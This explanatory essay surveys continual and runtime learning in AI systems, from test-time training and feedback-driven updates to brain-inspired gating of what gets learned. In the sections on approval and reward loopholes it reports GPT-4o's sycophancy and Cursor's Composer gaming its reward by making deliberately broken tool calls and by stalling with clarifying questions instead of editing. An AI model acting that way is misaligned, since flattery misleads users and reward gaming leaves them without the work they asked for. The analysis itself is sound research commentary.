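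Before release, the model learned how to turn tokens into keys and values and how to compute η, θ and α for each token. These learned rules determine what the memory stores and forgets. Only the memory's contents change during use.

The largest version of Titans had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, the best version of Titans reached a perplexity of 18.61, compared with 25.21 for a standard Transformer and 19.88 for the strongest rival. Its average accuracy on eight tests of language and common sense was 52.5 per cent, compared with 48.6 for the Transformer and 51.4 for the rival. Removing the forgetting term from the memory module lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent. The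 researchers did not test a version with the memory frozen, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from changing weights during use.

On hidden-string tests, Titans did far better than TTT-E2E. One version found 95.2 per cent of hidden words in texts of 16,000 tokens, where three rival designs found none. But in later tests by some of the same researchers, where the hidden string was a long random identifier, Titans found it 21.2 per cent of the time at that length and a Transformer 40.8 per cent. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original description left parts of the architecture ambiguous, so two programs called Titans may differ.

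The later results come from *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which describes an ordinary Transformer as a system with two extreme speeds, because its attention responds to every new token and its MLPs never change after training. The paper proposes a chain of MLPs that update at different rates. One might take a gradient step every 500 tokens and another every 8,000, each using all the data since its last step. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. A slower block retains more, so it may still hold what the fast block has lost.

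Their full design, Hope, combines such a chain with a version of Titans that also generates its own targets and learning rates. To test continual learning, they converted existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, by setting the MLPs to update at different speeds and training on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn, in stages, categories of text such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. Hope was more accurate than Elastic Weight Consolidation, than a method with a separate external learner, and than the original architecture, which had the same extra training and learned from examples in its context. A form of Hope was also the version that nearly recovered its performance on the first language in the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang.

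These results support updating at several speeds, but the language experiment had only two stages and the bank data had only 77 categories. A deployed model would receive an open-ended stream of data in which no one marks where the subject changes.

### Adapting to a subject from its questions

The systems described so far needed special training to make their updates useful. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TLM, a method meant to work without it. TLM adapts an existing model to a new field, such as medicine or agriculture, using only the questions people ask. It lowers the model's perplexity on those questions, so the model learns to predict how people in that field write. It trains only a low-rank adapter to limit forgetting.

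The method assumes that a model that predicts the question better will also answer it better. Hu and colleagues give a condition for this. Let *g*ₓ be the gradient of the log-probability of the question, and *g*ᵧ the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer to it. After one small step with learning rate η:

new log-probability of the answer ≈ old log-probability + η × (gₓ · gᵧ)

If the product in brackets is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that makes the question more probable also makes the right answer more probable. If the product is negative, the same step makes the right answer less probable.

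They checked the condition on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and it held in 98.75 per cent of 400 batches of 50 questions and answers from specialised fields. On their benchmark, TLM improved on the original models by at least 20 per cent in adapting to specialised knowledge. An older approach that makes a model more confident in its own answers could reduce performance.

This is the best evidence here that an ordinary model can learn something useful from raw inputs, and it weakens the objection that only specially trained models benefit. However, Hu and colleagues could check their condition only because they had the right answers, which an operator would lack. They also checked it over batches of 50 questions, and a batch's average can be positive even if some questions push the model the wrong way. The questions came from a curated benchmark, so they contained few of the errors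 and manipulation attempts that real users would introduce.

TLM also gives more weight to questions with high perplexity, on the grounds that the model learns more from them, although garbled messages are hard to predict too. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model first picks out the passages of a long text that bear on its task, then trains only on those. The paper found that choosing the right passages was a key part of making such training work. Both methods are selective because some incoming data is better to learn from than the rest.

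### Better predictions, worse answers

The condition fails when the incoming text is wrong. Suppose a model that completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. Ten users write the sentence in their messages, and seven of them end it with Sydney. The model's average loss on these ten endings is:

−(0.7 × ln 0.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.8) ≈ 1.19

Gradient steps on the messages raise the probability of Sydney. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model matches its users by giving Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. That is roughly half the original loss, but the model will now usually complete the sentence with the wrong city. In the formula, *g*ₓ points towards Sydney and *g*ᵧ towards Canberra, so their product is negative.

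A defender of the method could answer that a good model can learn that users often name Sydney as Australia's capital and still answer Canberra itself. Large models can do this to some extent, since they learned from an internet full of mistakes and usually answer such questions correctly. But TLM relies on the same weights to predict users' text and to produce answers, so that better predictions lead to better answers. Mistakes can therefore carry over from questions to answers, just as medical terms do.

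Developers already deal with this problem before release. After training a model to predict text, they train it further with labels and rewards so that it gives helpful and accurate answers. A model that learned during use from prediction alone would repeat the first stage without the second, and might gradually lose some of what the second stage taught it.

Even when the data contain no mistakes, a network can predict well and still act badly. A taxi program could learn to forecast the length of every trip perfectly without learning the fare. A household robot could learn to predict exactly how a cup will fall when released, and its prediction error would be just as low whether or not it should have released the cup.

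For some tasks there is no gap, because the prediction is what users want. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory from Titans as a forecaster, on seven datasets covering electricity, traffic and weather. It had the lowest mean squared error on all seven, with 0.231 on the weather data compared with 0.255 for the next best. A weather service that updates its model on each day's readings is training it on what customers want forecast. A faulty thermometer could still mislead the model, but later readings will ordinarily correct a bad forecast.

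Learning from raw data is also fairly safe when a model can already do its task and makes mistakes only because the input is unfamiliar. A medical chatbot may be able to choose the right treatment but misread a local abbreviation. It would benefit from learning to predict how patients write, but not from learning to predict which treatments they believe in.

### What happens after the reset

TTT-E2E and the memory in Titans work largely because of their earlier training. Dynamic evaluation barely helped the small Transformer without attention, but similar updates helped a great deal once the outer loop had prepared the starting weights. This might suggest that the useful signal came from training before release and that incoming data alone was not enough.

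Both loops of TTT-E2E learn by predicting text, so neither needs labeled data. During training, the outer loop measures the effect of the updates over many texts and adjusts the starting weights until the updates help. In live use, the model updates without that check, so it relies on the new text being similar enough to the training texts for the updates to help again.

The outer loop also prepares the model only for the kind of use it was trained on. In TTT-E2E, that means up to about 128 updates on a single text, after which the program restores the starting weights. Nothing in this training favours weights that would still work after a year of conversations. An error that recurs in every update adds up, so one too small to notice after 128 updates could do serious harm after many thousands.

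Most of these systems therefore give little direct evidence about persistent updates. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of learning from context, whose results do "not persist once the current context is removed". *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory, makes the same point and calls the process memorisation instead. On this view, changing weights in a memory module is a compact way to remember the current text, and clearing the memory afterwards removes any bad update. A developer could use such a module and still keep the model's weights fixed between sessions.

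Some evidence suggests that keeping updates can help. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier study of a program that controlled a robot from a video of its workstation. The program kept learning from the video by self-supervision, making its own practice tasks from the images. It improved much more when the researchers did not reset its weights between predictions. Successive frames show the same table under the same light, so what the program learned from one remained useful for the next. TLM also carries its adapter from one batch of questions to the next within a field.

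In both cases the data stayed on one subject. A general chatbot may receive a legal question, a poem and a request for code within a minute, and an update that helps with one will not necessarily help with the others. Persistent learning from data alone is therefore most plausible where the stream changes slowly and comes from a trustworthy source. Even there, an operator would need to run occasional tests with known answers to check whether the updates were still helping.

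### The cost of separate weights

One way to keep a stream consistent is to give each user a separate set of changing weights, so that a lawyer's updates do not mix with a poet's. The version of TTT-E2E with 760 million weights updates 88 million of them. At two bytes per weight, a common format, one user's copy takes 176 megabytes and a million copies take 176 terabytes. If a model with 100 billion weights changed the same share, each copy would take about 23 gigabytes.

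During a long conversation, the changing weights are a compact form of memory. A Transformer with full attention stores a key and a value for every token in every block. For a model with the dimensions of this one, that is 73,728 numbers per token, so the store outgrows the 88 million weights after about 1,200 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it is more than 100 times as large. However, the provider can delete the keys and values when the conversation ends and rebuild them if the user returns, keeping only the text, which takes up about half a megabyte. The provider has to store persistent weights between visits and load them again each time.

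Separate weights also make a service harder to run efficiently. Providers normally process many users' requests together on the same chips, which works well because the requests all use the same weights. With private updates, users can still share the frozen layers, but the chips need a different copy of the updated layers for each user. Each update also requires computing a gradient, in addition to producing an answer.

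Changing fewer weights would reduce the cost, but it would also limit how much the model can learn. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of the 24 layers, the model could not keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but it could when they updated six. Low-rank adapters are even smaller, so they have less room for a new body of knowledge. A provider can avoid most of these costs by sharing one set of changing weights among users, but then users' mistakes affect everyone again.

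## The case for learning from the results of use

A taxi program that has learned to predict the length of every trip still needs the driver to report what the trip cost. Supporters of learning from consequences want AI systems to collect such feedback continuously. After the model acts, an update makes the actions that turned out well more likely. Results depend on what the model did, so they can carry information that incoming text lacks. Whether they show clearly enough what the model should have done varies greatly from one use to the next.

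### The demand for learning on the job

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training AI systems with rewards), made the broadest case for learning from the results of use in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but won't take it beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science. In their proposal, future agents would learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a language tutor.

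"Welcome to the Era of Experience" claims that experience can outgrow human data. One of its supporting examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, which began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. But AlphaProof had an ideal source of feedback, because the software gives a reliable verdict on every attempt, and hardly any chatbot users do that.

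The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more concerned with ordinary usefulness. In a June 2025 essay, he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Patel thinks people are valuable at work largely because they pick up small improvements as they go. Transformer quotes him calling language models' inability to do this a "huge huge problem". He didn't expect a solution within the next few years.

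Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on his podcast some months later. Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

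Douglas's prediction does not yet appear to have come true. *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, gives AI systems series of related tasks on which experience ought to help. Systems with dedicated memory management did worse than a model that kept its earlier work in its context. Even that model relied too heavily on recent tasks and neglected older ones that mattered more. The benchmark provides little evidence about weight updates, but its results suggest that Patel's complaint still stands.

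Some writers doubt that the missing ability matters as much as he thinks. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models could transform society without it.

### Clicks and accepted code

Learning from results already works where results are quick and plentiful. In *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), McMahan, Holt and colleagues described how Google estimated the probability that someone would click on an advertisement. The model learned from a stream of results and used each one only once. It was a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network, so its update is easy to follow. For a feature that is present, such as a word in the advertisement, the gradient is:

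predicted probability of a click − result

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a viewer will click an advertisement, and the result is recorded as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If the model predicts 0.02, a click raises the weight by 0.98 times the learning rate, and a non-click lowers it by 0.02 times the learning rate. Over 100 viewers, two clicks and 98 non-clicks cancel exactly, so the prediction settles at 0.02 if 2 per cent of viewers click. If people's habits change, the updates no longer cancel, and the prediction moves towards the new click rate. Nobody has to judge whether the advertisement is good, because the model is only supposed to predict clicks.

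ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does something similar with neural networks. *Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues, describes a recommendation system that copies new weights into the live service about every minute. These weights mainly represent particular users and items, while the rest of the network changes about once a day. The system makes persistent runtime updates in the full sense, and is probably the best evidence that a company can do so at scale.

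Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts its traffic at more than 400 million requests a day, many of which show whether someone wanted a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, then:

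expected reward for suggesting = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of −0.15. The average is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, and a developer who wants a more selective model can change the rewards for acceptance and rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

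To turn rewards into updates, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action

With the simplified numbers, an acceptance counts three times as much as a rejection, in the opposite direction. The calculation is accurate only for actions that the current model took, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, this took an hour and a half to two hours.

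The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. On the same number of requests, users would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had accepted 25 of the old model's suggestions and rejected 75, they would have accepted about 25 of the new model's and rejected about 54 on the same requests. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much less than the growing expertise Patel has in mind.

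A company can get some of this benefit without changing the model. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor. Copilot had a small separate filter that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score fell below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor preferred to train the main model because that model already had a much richer representation of the code than any filter.

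Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a computer quite well for training, but have much more trouble simulating the person directing the work. Learning from real users avoids that problem. In a controlled comparison with people doing real work, quality improved modestly. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Response times fell by 10.3 per cent.

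Feedback is better still when it measures the outcome directly. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system that chooses hardware for AI training jobs in a large computing fleet. Each job it places adds a measurement of how fast the job ran, without relying on anyone's opinion of the result. Every night LEAP trains a new model on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and keeps the most recent day aside for testing.

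LEAP saves each night's model as a fixed version, and launch software uses a pointer to find the current one. Cursor's models also change only between versions, which come a few hours apart. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, similarly defines an update as a round of training on recorded drives, away from the vehicle, that produces a candidate for release. The success of these systems is therefore better evidence for frequent retraining than for changing weights during a conversation.

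*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests updates during use more directly, on a monitor that predicts whether a robot will fail. The method updates only the readout, the last step, which turns the network's internal activity into a forecast. The researchers scored monitors by how often they rate a failing run as riskier than a successful one. On two sets of simulated tasks, continued updating raised this score by 0.046 compared with fitting the readout once and freezing it. A version that trained the whole network during use did not clearly beat the frozen monitor on any set. The gain therefore came from updating only a small part of the network, on a question with an unusually clear answer. It was also smaller in the first 20 runs after conditions changed, when a user would presumably want it most.

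Factories are another promising setting, since a machine eventually shows whether a prediction about it was right. But a model that learns from new results can still forget old ones. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) address this problem for plants that can't store their historical data. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs approximate training examples from the network's own weights and mixes them with the new data. They report large gains in tests that included predictive maintenance on a precision-machining line at Bosch. The method still depends on the quality of the feedback, because remembering past results doesn't make them correct.

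### Silence and late answers

Most people who use a chatbot give no explicit feedback, so a developer who wants to learn from them has to infer their opinion from what they do. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method in which the software records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds or has made another edit. The model is therefore trained to treat a suggestion as bad even when the programmer stopped to answer the phone, or liked the suggestion and typed something similar by hand.

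Errors like these may average out with enough data, provided they affect good and bad suggestions equally. Jackson and colleagues say that their training objective is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Suppose half of all users are satisfied and an update raises this to 51 per cent. To detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, a developer would need ratings from roughly 40,000 users of each version. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, each version would need 4 million users. Cursor can gather this much data in hours, but a hospital with its own model may never gather enough.

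Useful feedback can also arrive very late. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) proposes a way for Ford to adjust a fault detector as the company learns which transmissions were faulty. The system would count a transmission as sound only after a year without a warranty claim. By then the factory may have changed the part or its supplier, in which case the update would be based on an outdated product.

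When labels arrive late, retraining more often is not always better. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) treats when to retrain as a decision to be learned, since each round costs money and can introduce new faults. In its tests with delayed labels, a cautious policy for choosing when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

Coding may lose some of its advantage. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. A single judgment on hundreds of steps gives the model less help in finding which ones went wrong.

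### What the system never tried

When a model learns from use, its training data include the result of the answer it gave, but not the results that other answers would have had. A driver who takes the motorway has the same problem, because they never find out how long the back road would have taken.

Suppose a support chatbot can give two kinds of answer. The first solves the problem 60 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, but the chatbot has to estimate these rates from its results. By bad luck, the second kind helps only two of the first five people who receive it, so its estimated success rate is 40 per cent. If the chatbot always gives the kind of answer with the higher estimate, it will now stick with the first kind and never collect the data that would correct the mistake, even with a million users.

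*Fundamental limitations of online supervised learning in dynamic control loops* (Pintye, Kovács and Lovas, 2025) examines a subtler version in a simulated cloud service. At each moment, a controller can add or remove up to ten virtual machines, which gives it 21 options. A small neural network predicts how far each option would leave the service from its target, and the controller picks the best. The controller then observes the outcome of that option alone and updates the network with a gradient step on its prediction error. As the network improves, the service spends more of its time in well-regulated conditions, so the network trains on an ever narrower range of conditions, which can leave it fragile when the workload changes.

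Pintye and colleagues' remedy is to override the controller from time to time and force the service into conditions it would otherwise avoid. They report that this made learning more stable and could lower the total error. Developers who add this kind of randomness can also give more weight to results from answers the system rarely gives. If it gives an answer 5 per cent of the time, each result for that answer counts 20 times in the average. This makes the average right in the long run, but one user's bad luck can distort it when there are few results.

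The remedy requires giving some users an answer the model considers worse. A cloud provider can tolerate a few idle machines, and an advertiser can tolerate a few wasted slots. But a medical chatbot can't recommend treatments at random to learn what they do, so the missing results will probably remain unavailable in the areas where mistakes matter most.

### Approval in place of correctness

Collecting more data does not fix feedback that measures the wrong thing. Suppose people approve of flattering answers 60 per cent of the time and candid ones 50 per cent. A model trained on their approval will learn to flatter, and it will learn faster with more ratings. If users also reward a model for giving in when they press it, it could gradually stop refusing requests.

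OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It did not say how much of the harm came from the ratings alone.

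This update was periodic, not live, but the case matters for live learning because the same ratings would be the most obvious signal for a chatbot that learned during use. OpenAI's testing nearly caught the fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the good results from its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users.

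Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of what hostile users can do. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, a vice president at the company, blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, but he gave few details. Some of the worst posts required no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat their words. Microsoft does not seem to have published a full account of how Tay learned, so it is unclear whether conversations changed any weights, and Tay is therefore poor evidence about runtime updates. The incident is still good evidence that people will attack a public system they believe they can influence.

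Even without attackers, the company that collects the feedback decides what counts as success. Transformer quotes Lambert, who worries about rapid, personalised feedback to AI systems that companies own and says that, on the present path, he would rather the public didn't have continual learning. A social media feed that learns from clicks gets very good at producing clicks, whether or not its users are later glad they clicked.

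### Loopholes in the reward

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer calculates it, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor has disclosed two cases. In one, the flaw involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. If an honest attempt would have earned −0.4 on average, a broken call avoided that negative reward. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

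The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

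Both loopholes resemble the rule for Tab, where showing nothing earns a reward of zero. Cursor wants this for Tab because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. But Composer's users have asked for work to be done, so a model that avoids every risk of a bad result is useless to them. A reward that suits one product can therefore fail in the next, even at a company with long experience of the method.

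### The defenders' reply

Supporters of learning from use mostly accept these problems and regard them as faults to fix. Jackson and colleagues argue that real use has an advantage over simulated training, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and notice when a model stops helping, so each attempt to game the reward shows developers a fault to fix. The two Composer cases support this argument, since Cursor found and fixed both. But the argument is strongest for faults that annoy users. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its user trial because people liked the flattery at first.

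They would also choose better measures. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better sign of quality than whether someone pressed a key, and LEAP's measured speeds are better still. Silver and Sutton suggest computing a system's reward from measurements of the world, such as sleep and heart rate, and using the user's satisfaction to adjust which measurements count and how much. This should reduce the day-to-day reward for flattery, although an easily pleased user could still steer the system toward the wrong measurements.

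The remaining safeguard is to check each version before release, as Cursor does with Composer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a framework published in 2026, adds the options of warning staff or restoring an earlier version when the data shift. Tests with known answers can also expose faults that users don't report. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports that an earlier maintenance assistant at Bosch found the right documents with only 61.5 per cent accuracy in test runs.

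These checks catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would add evaluations for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, which should stop the same fault from recurring. Faults that take longer to appear are harder to catch. If Composer wrote code with a security flaw that was discovered three months later, users would have kept the code, and it would have been rewarded as a success. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could have released more than 400 newer versions by then, each trained partly on the behaviour of the one before.

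## The case that something must judge what is learned

The test that Cursor runs on each new version of Composer is a gate, because it determines whether a change to the weights survives. By then, though, billions of tokens of use have already shaped the change. Supporters of gating want the selection to begin earlier, when an experience first has a chance to alter a weight. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

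1. Most of what a model meets in use is routine, wrong or irrelevant to its task.
2. A learner without a gate adjusts its weights to all of it.
3. These adjustments overwrite useful knowledge or add errors, and they accumulate.
4. A model that learns safely during use therefore needs something that decides whether to learn from an experience, what the lesson is, which weights to change, how strongly to change them, and whether to keep the change afterwards.

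Suppose the taxi program has learned the correct rate of 3 euros per kilometre, and a driver who charged 6 euros for a 2 km trip types 60. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (6 − 60) = −216, so at a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises from 3 to 13.8. The program will quote the next passenger 27.60 euros for the same trip.

A person in charge of the program would first ask whether 60 was a typing error. If it wasn't, the tariff could have risen, which should change the rate per kilometre; airport trips could now carry a surcharge, which needs a separate weight; or this driver could be overcharging, which should change nothing. With only one report, the person would probably make only a small change, and would undo it if the next day's fares didn't fit the change.

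Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate the first premise with cars passing on a highway. People who watch them remember the one that had an accident and almost none of the others. The second premise fits Hebbian learning, a classic model of the brain in which the connection between two neurons (a synapse) changes when both are active together. Every joint activation can alter the connection, whether or not the change is useful, so a network that learns this way soon fills its memory and overwrites old contents.

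The second premise is weaker for the gradient steps that train language models, because text that a model already predicts well usually changes the weights very little. The text that changes them most includes both new information and nonsense. The third premise also has exceptions. Google's click predictor learned from every result without a filter, because clicks and non-clicks together pulled its predictions toward the true click rate. The argument is strongest for systems like chatbots, whose users may make the same mistake or deliberately repeat one.

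Developers already make all five decisions before release. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) proposes to automate this work with a controller called System M. It would monitor a few summary measures, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and use them to connect or disconnect the parts of the system that learn and remember.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that current methods still need people to supply neatly packaged data, and need careful coordination to update the right parts of a model at the right time. He also warned that systems with several learning parts become hard to control, because when something goes wrong it is unclear which part caused it. A controller like System M would add another part to check.

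### A synapse that waits for a signal

The most detailed model of a gate comes from neuroscience. In a three-factor learning rule, joint activity in two neurons does not change the synapse between them by itself. It leaves a temporary mark called an eligibility trace, and the synapse changes only if a further signal arrives before the mark fades:

change in weight = learning rate × eligibility trace × modulating signal

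If the modulating signal is zero, the weight stays the same. If it is negative, the weight moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose a rat turns left at a junction in a maze and finds food one second later. The turn leaves a trace of 1 on the synapses that link the junction to turning left, and the trace fades to 0.37 by the time the rat finds the food. In reward learning, the modulating signal is the reward minus the expected reward. If the food is worth 1 and the rat expected 0.2, the signal is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each marked synapse strengthens by 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.8 ≈ 0.03. After many successful runs the rat expects the full reward, so the signal is zero and the weights stop changing, even though the rat still gets its food. If the food is then missing, the signal is −1 and the synapses weaken by about 0.04.

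Dopamine, the chemical that best fits this signal, reaches large areas of the brain at once, so it cannot single out a synapse. The trace does this. The synapses for turning right carry no trace, so the same dopamine does not change them. The trace determines which weights can change, and the signal determines whether they do and in which direction. Both affect the size of the change.

However, one broadcast number cannot give detailed feedback. It can indicate that turning left went well, but not which word a sentence should have contained. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the rule in which every neuron receives its own error signal. The standard method of computing gradients in artificial networks fits this version, but in a brain it would need a finely tuned circuit to carry the errors back.

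The trace also has to last the right length of time. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps at a bottle and gets it on the third try. If the trace lasted much less than a second, it would be gone before the milk arrived. If it lasted much longer, the two failed attempts would get nearly as much credit as the successful one. Theorists therefore predicted that the trace would last between 0.2 and 2 seconds for simple actions.

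In the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, Yagishita and colleagues activated both sides of a synapse for about a second and triggered dopamine release at various times. The synapse grew if the dopamine came during the activity or up to a second later, but not if it came two seconds early or four seconds late. In the cortex, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline strengthened synapses when it arrived up to five seconds after the activity, but not after ten. Serotonin weakened them, but it had to arrive sooner after the activity.

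The rule is less simple in the hippocampus, where some synapses change even without dopamine. One pattern of paired activity strengthened synapses if dopamine arrived within about a minute, but weakened them if none came. All these experiments triggered the activity artificially, and it remains uncertain how much of an animal's everyday learning works this way.

Surprise can also serve as the modulating signal. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a network that can recognise apples and then receives a picture of a banana. Recognition fails, which triggers a novelty signal throughout the network. Only synapses between the neurons that the banana activated are ready to change, so the network stores the banana without altering its memory of apples. In the brain, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and the first burst of dopamine all respond to novelty. Frémaux and Gerstner caution against assigning each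 chemical a single role, because dopamine may carry a mixture of novelty and reward signals.

The timing depends on how long the chemical lingers as well as on the trace. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes Izhikevich's model of dopamine, in which the concentration jumps with each release and then decays. Synapses that become active before the dopamine is gone can also change, so a slow signal can lead to credit for activity that came just after the reward.

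Brains seem to have a separate step for keeping a change. According to the synaptic tagging-and-capture hypothesis, activity that strengthens a synapse also leaves a tag on it that lasts about an hour. The strengthening then fades unless a further signal, such as dopamine, triggers the production of proteins that stabilise it.

### From the hippocampus to the cortex

Whole brain regions show a similar division between recording an experience and learning from it. People with damage to the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories and recalling recent ones. According to *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, the hippocampus learns quickly because its synapses develop quickly, but new memories overwrite older ones there. A brain with only this store would suffer catastrophic interference. The theory of complementary learning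 systems holds that the hippocampus records events fast, in sets of neurons that hardly overlap, and gradually trains the cortex, which learns more slowly and is more stable.

The training probably relies on replay. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how activity patterns from a rat's waking hours recur in its hippocampus, sped up, during rest and sleep. According to *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*, recalling an event while awake may have the same effect. Either way, the cortex can take in the event without disrupting what it already holds. Researchers have observed replay directly, but its role in training the cortex is still a hypothesis.

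Replay alone does not select what is learned. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) models the hippocampus as a "notebook" and the cortex as a "student". The notebook stored 100 examples from a simulated environment and replayed them to the student, which learned by gradient descent. When the environment was fully predictable, more replay always improved the student's performance on new examples. When about 80 per cent of the variation was predictable, replay helped at first but then did harm, because the student began to learn the noise in its examples. When only about 5 per cent was predictable, any replay could do harm.

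Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her cortex should learn that freshly picked strawberries taste sweet, but not that strawberries match her father's shirt. The hippocampus can keep the shirt as a detail of that day. The researchers propose that the brain transfers a memory to the cortex only as far as this improves its predictions, which requires what they call a supervisory process. In one version, the supervisor holds back a tenth of the stored examples from training and stops the replay when the student, the network that models the cortex, starts to make larger errors on them. In another, it estimates how predictable the environment is from how fast the student learns at first.

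They doubt that the brain literally sets memories aside for testing, and they consider the theory's fit with existing experiments inconclusive. An engineer could still build such a supervisor, but it would not catch widespread mistakes. If seven in ten users write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the mistake is a stable pattern that also appears in the messages set aside for testing, so the supervisor would let the model learn it.

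### A test before a memory changes

Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg began to develop in 1976, builds the gate into the memory itself. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, describe a family of networks based on it. An ART network stores categories, each with a template. When an input arrives, the network picks the category that responds most strongly and checks how well its template matches. In ART 1, the original version for yes-or-no features, the measure is:

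match = features shared by the input and the template ÷ features in the input

If the match reaches a threshold called vigilance, the network updates the template. If the match is below the threshold, the network sets that category aside and tries the next one. If no category matches well enough, the network creates a new one for the input.

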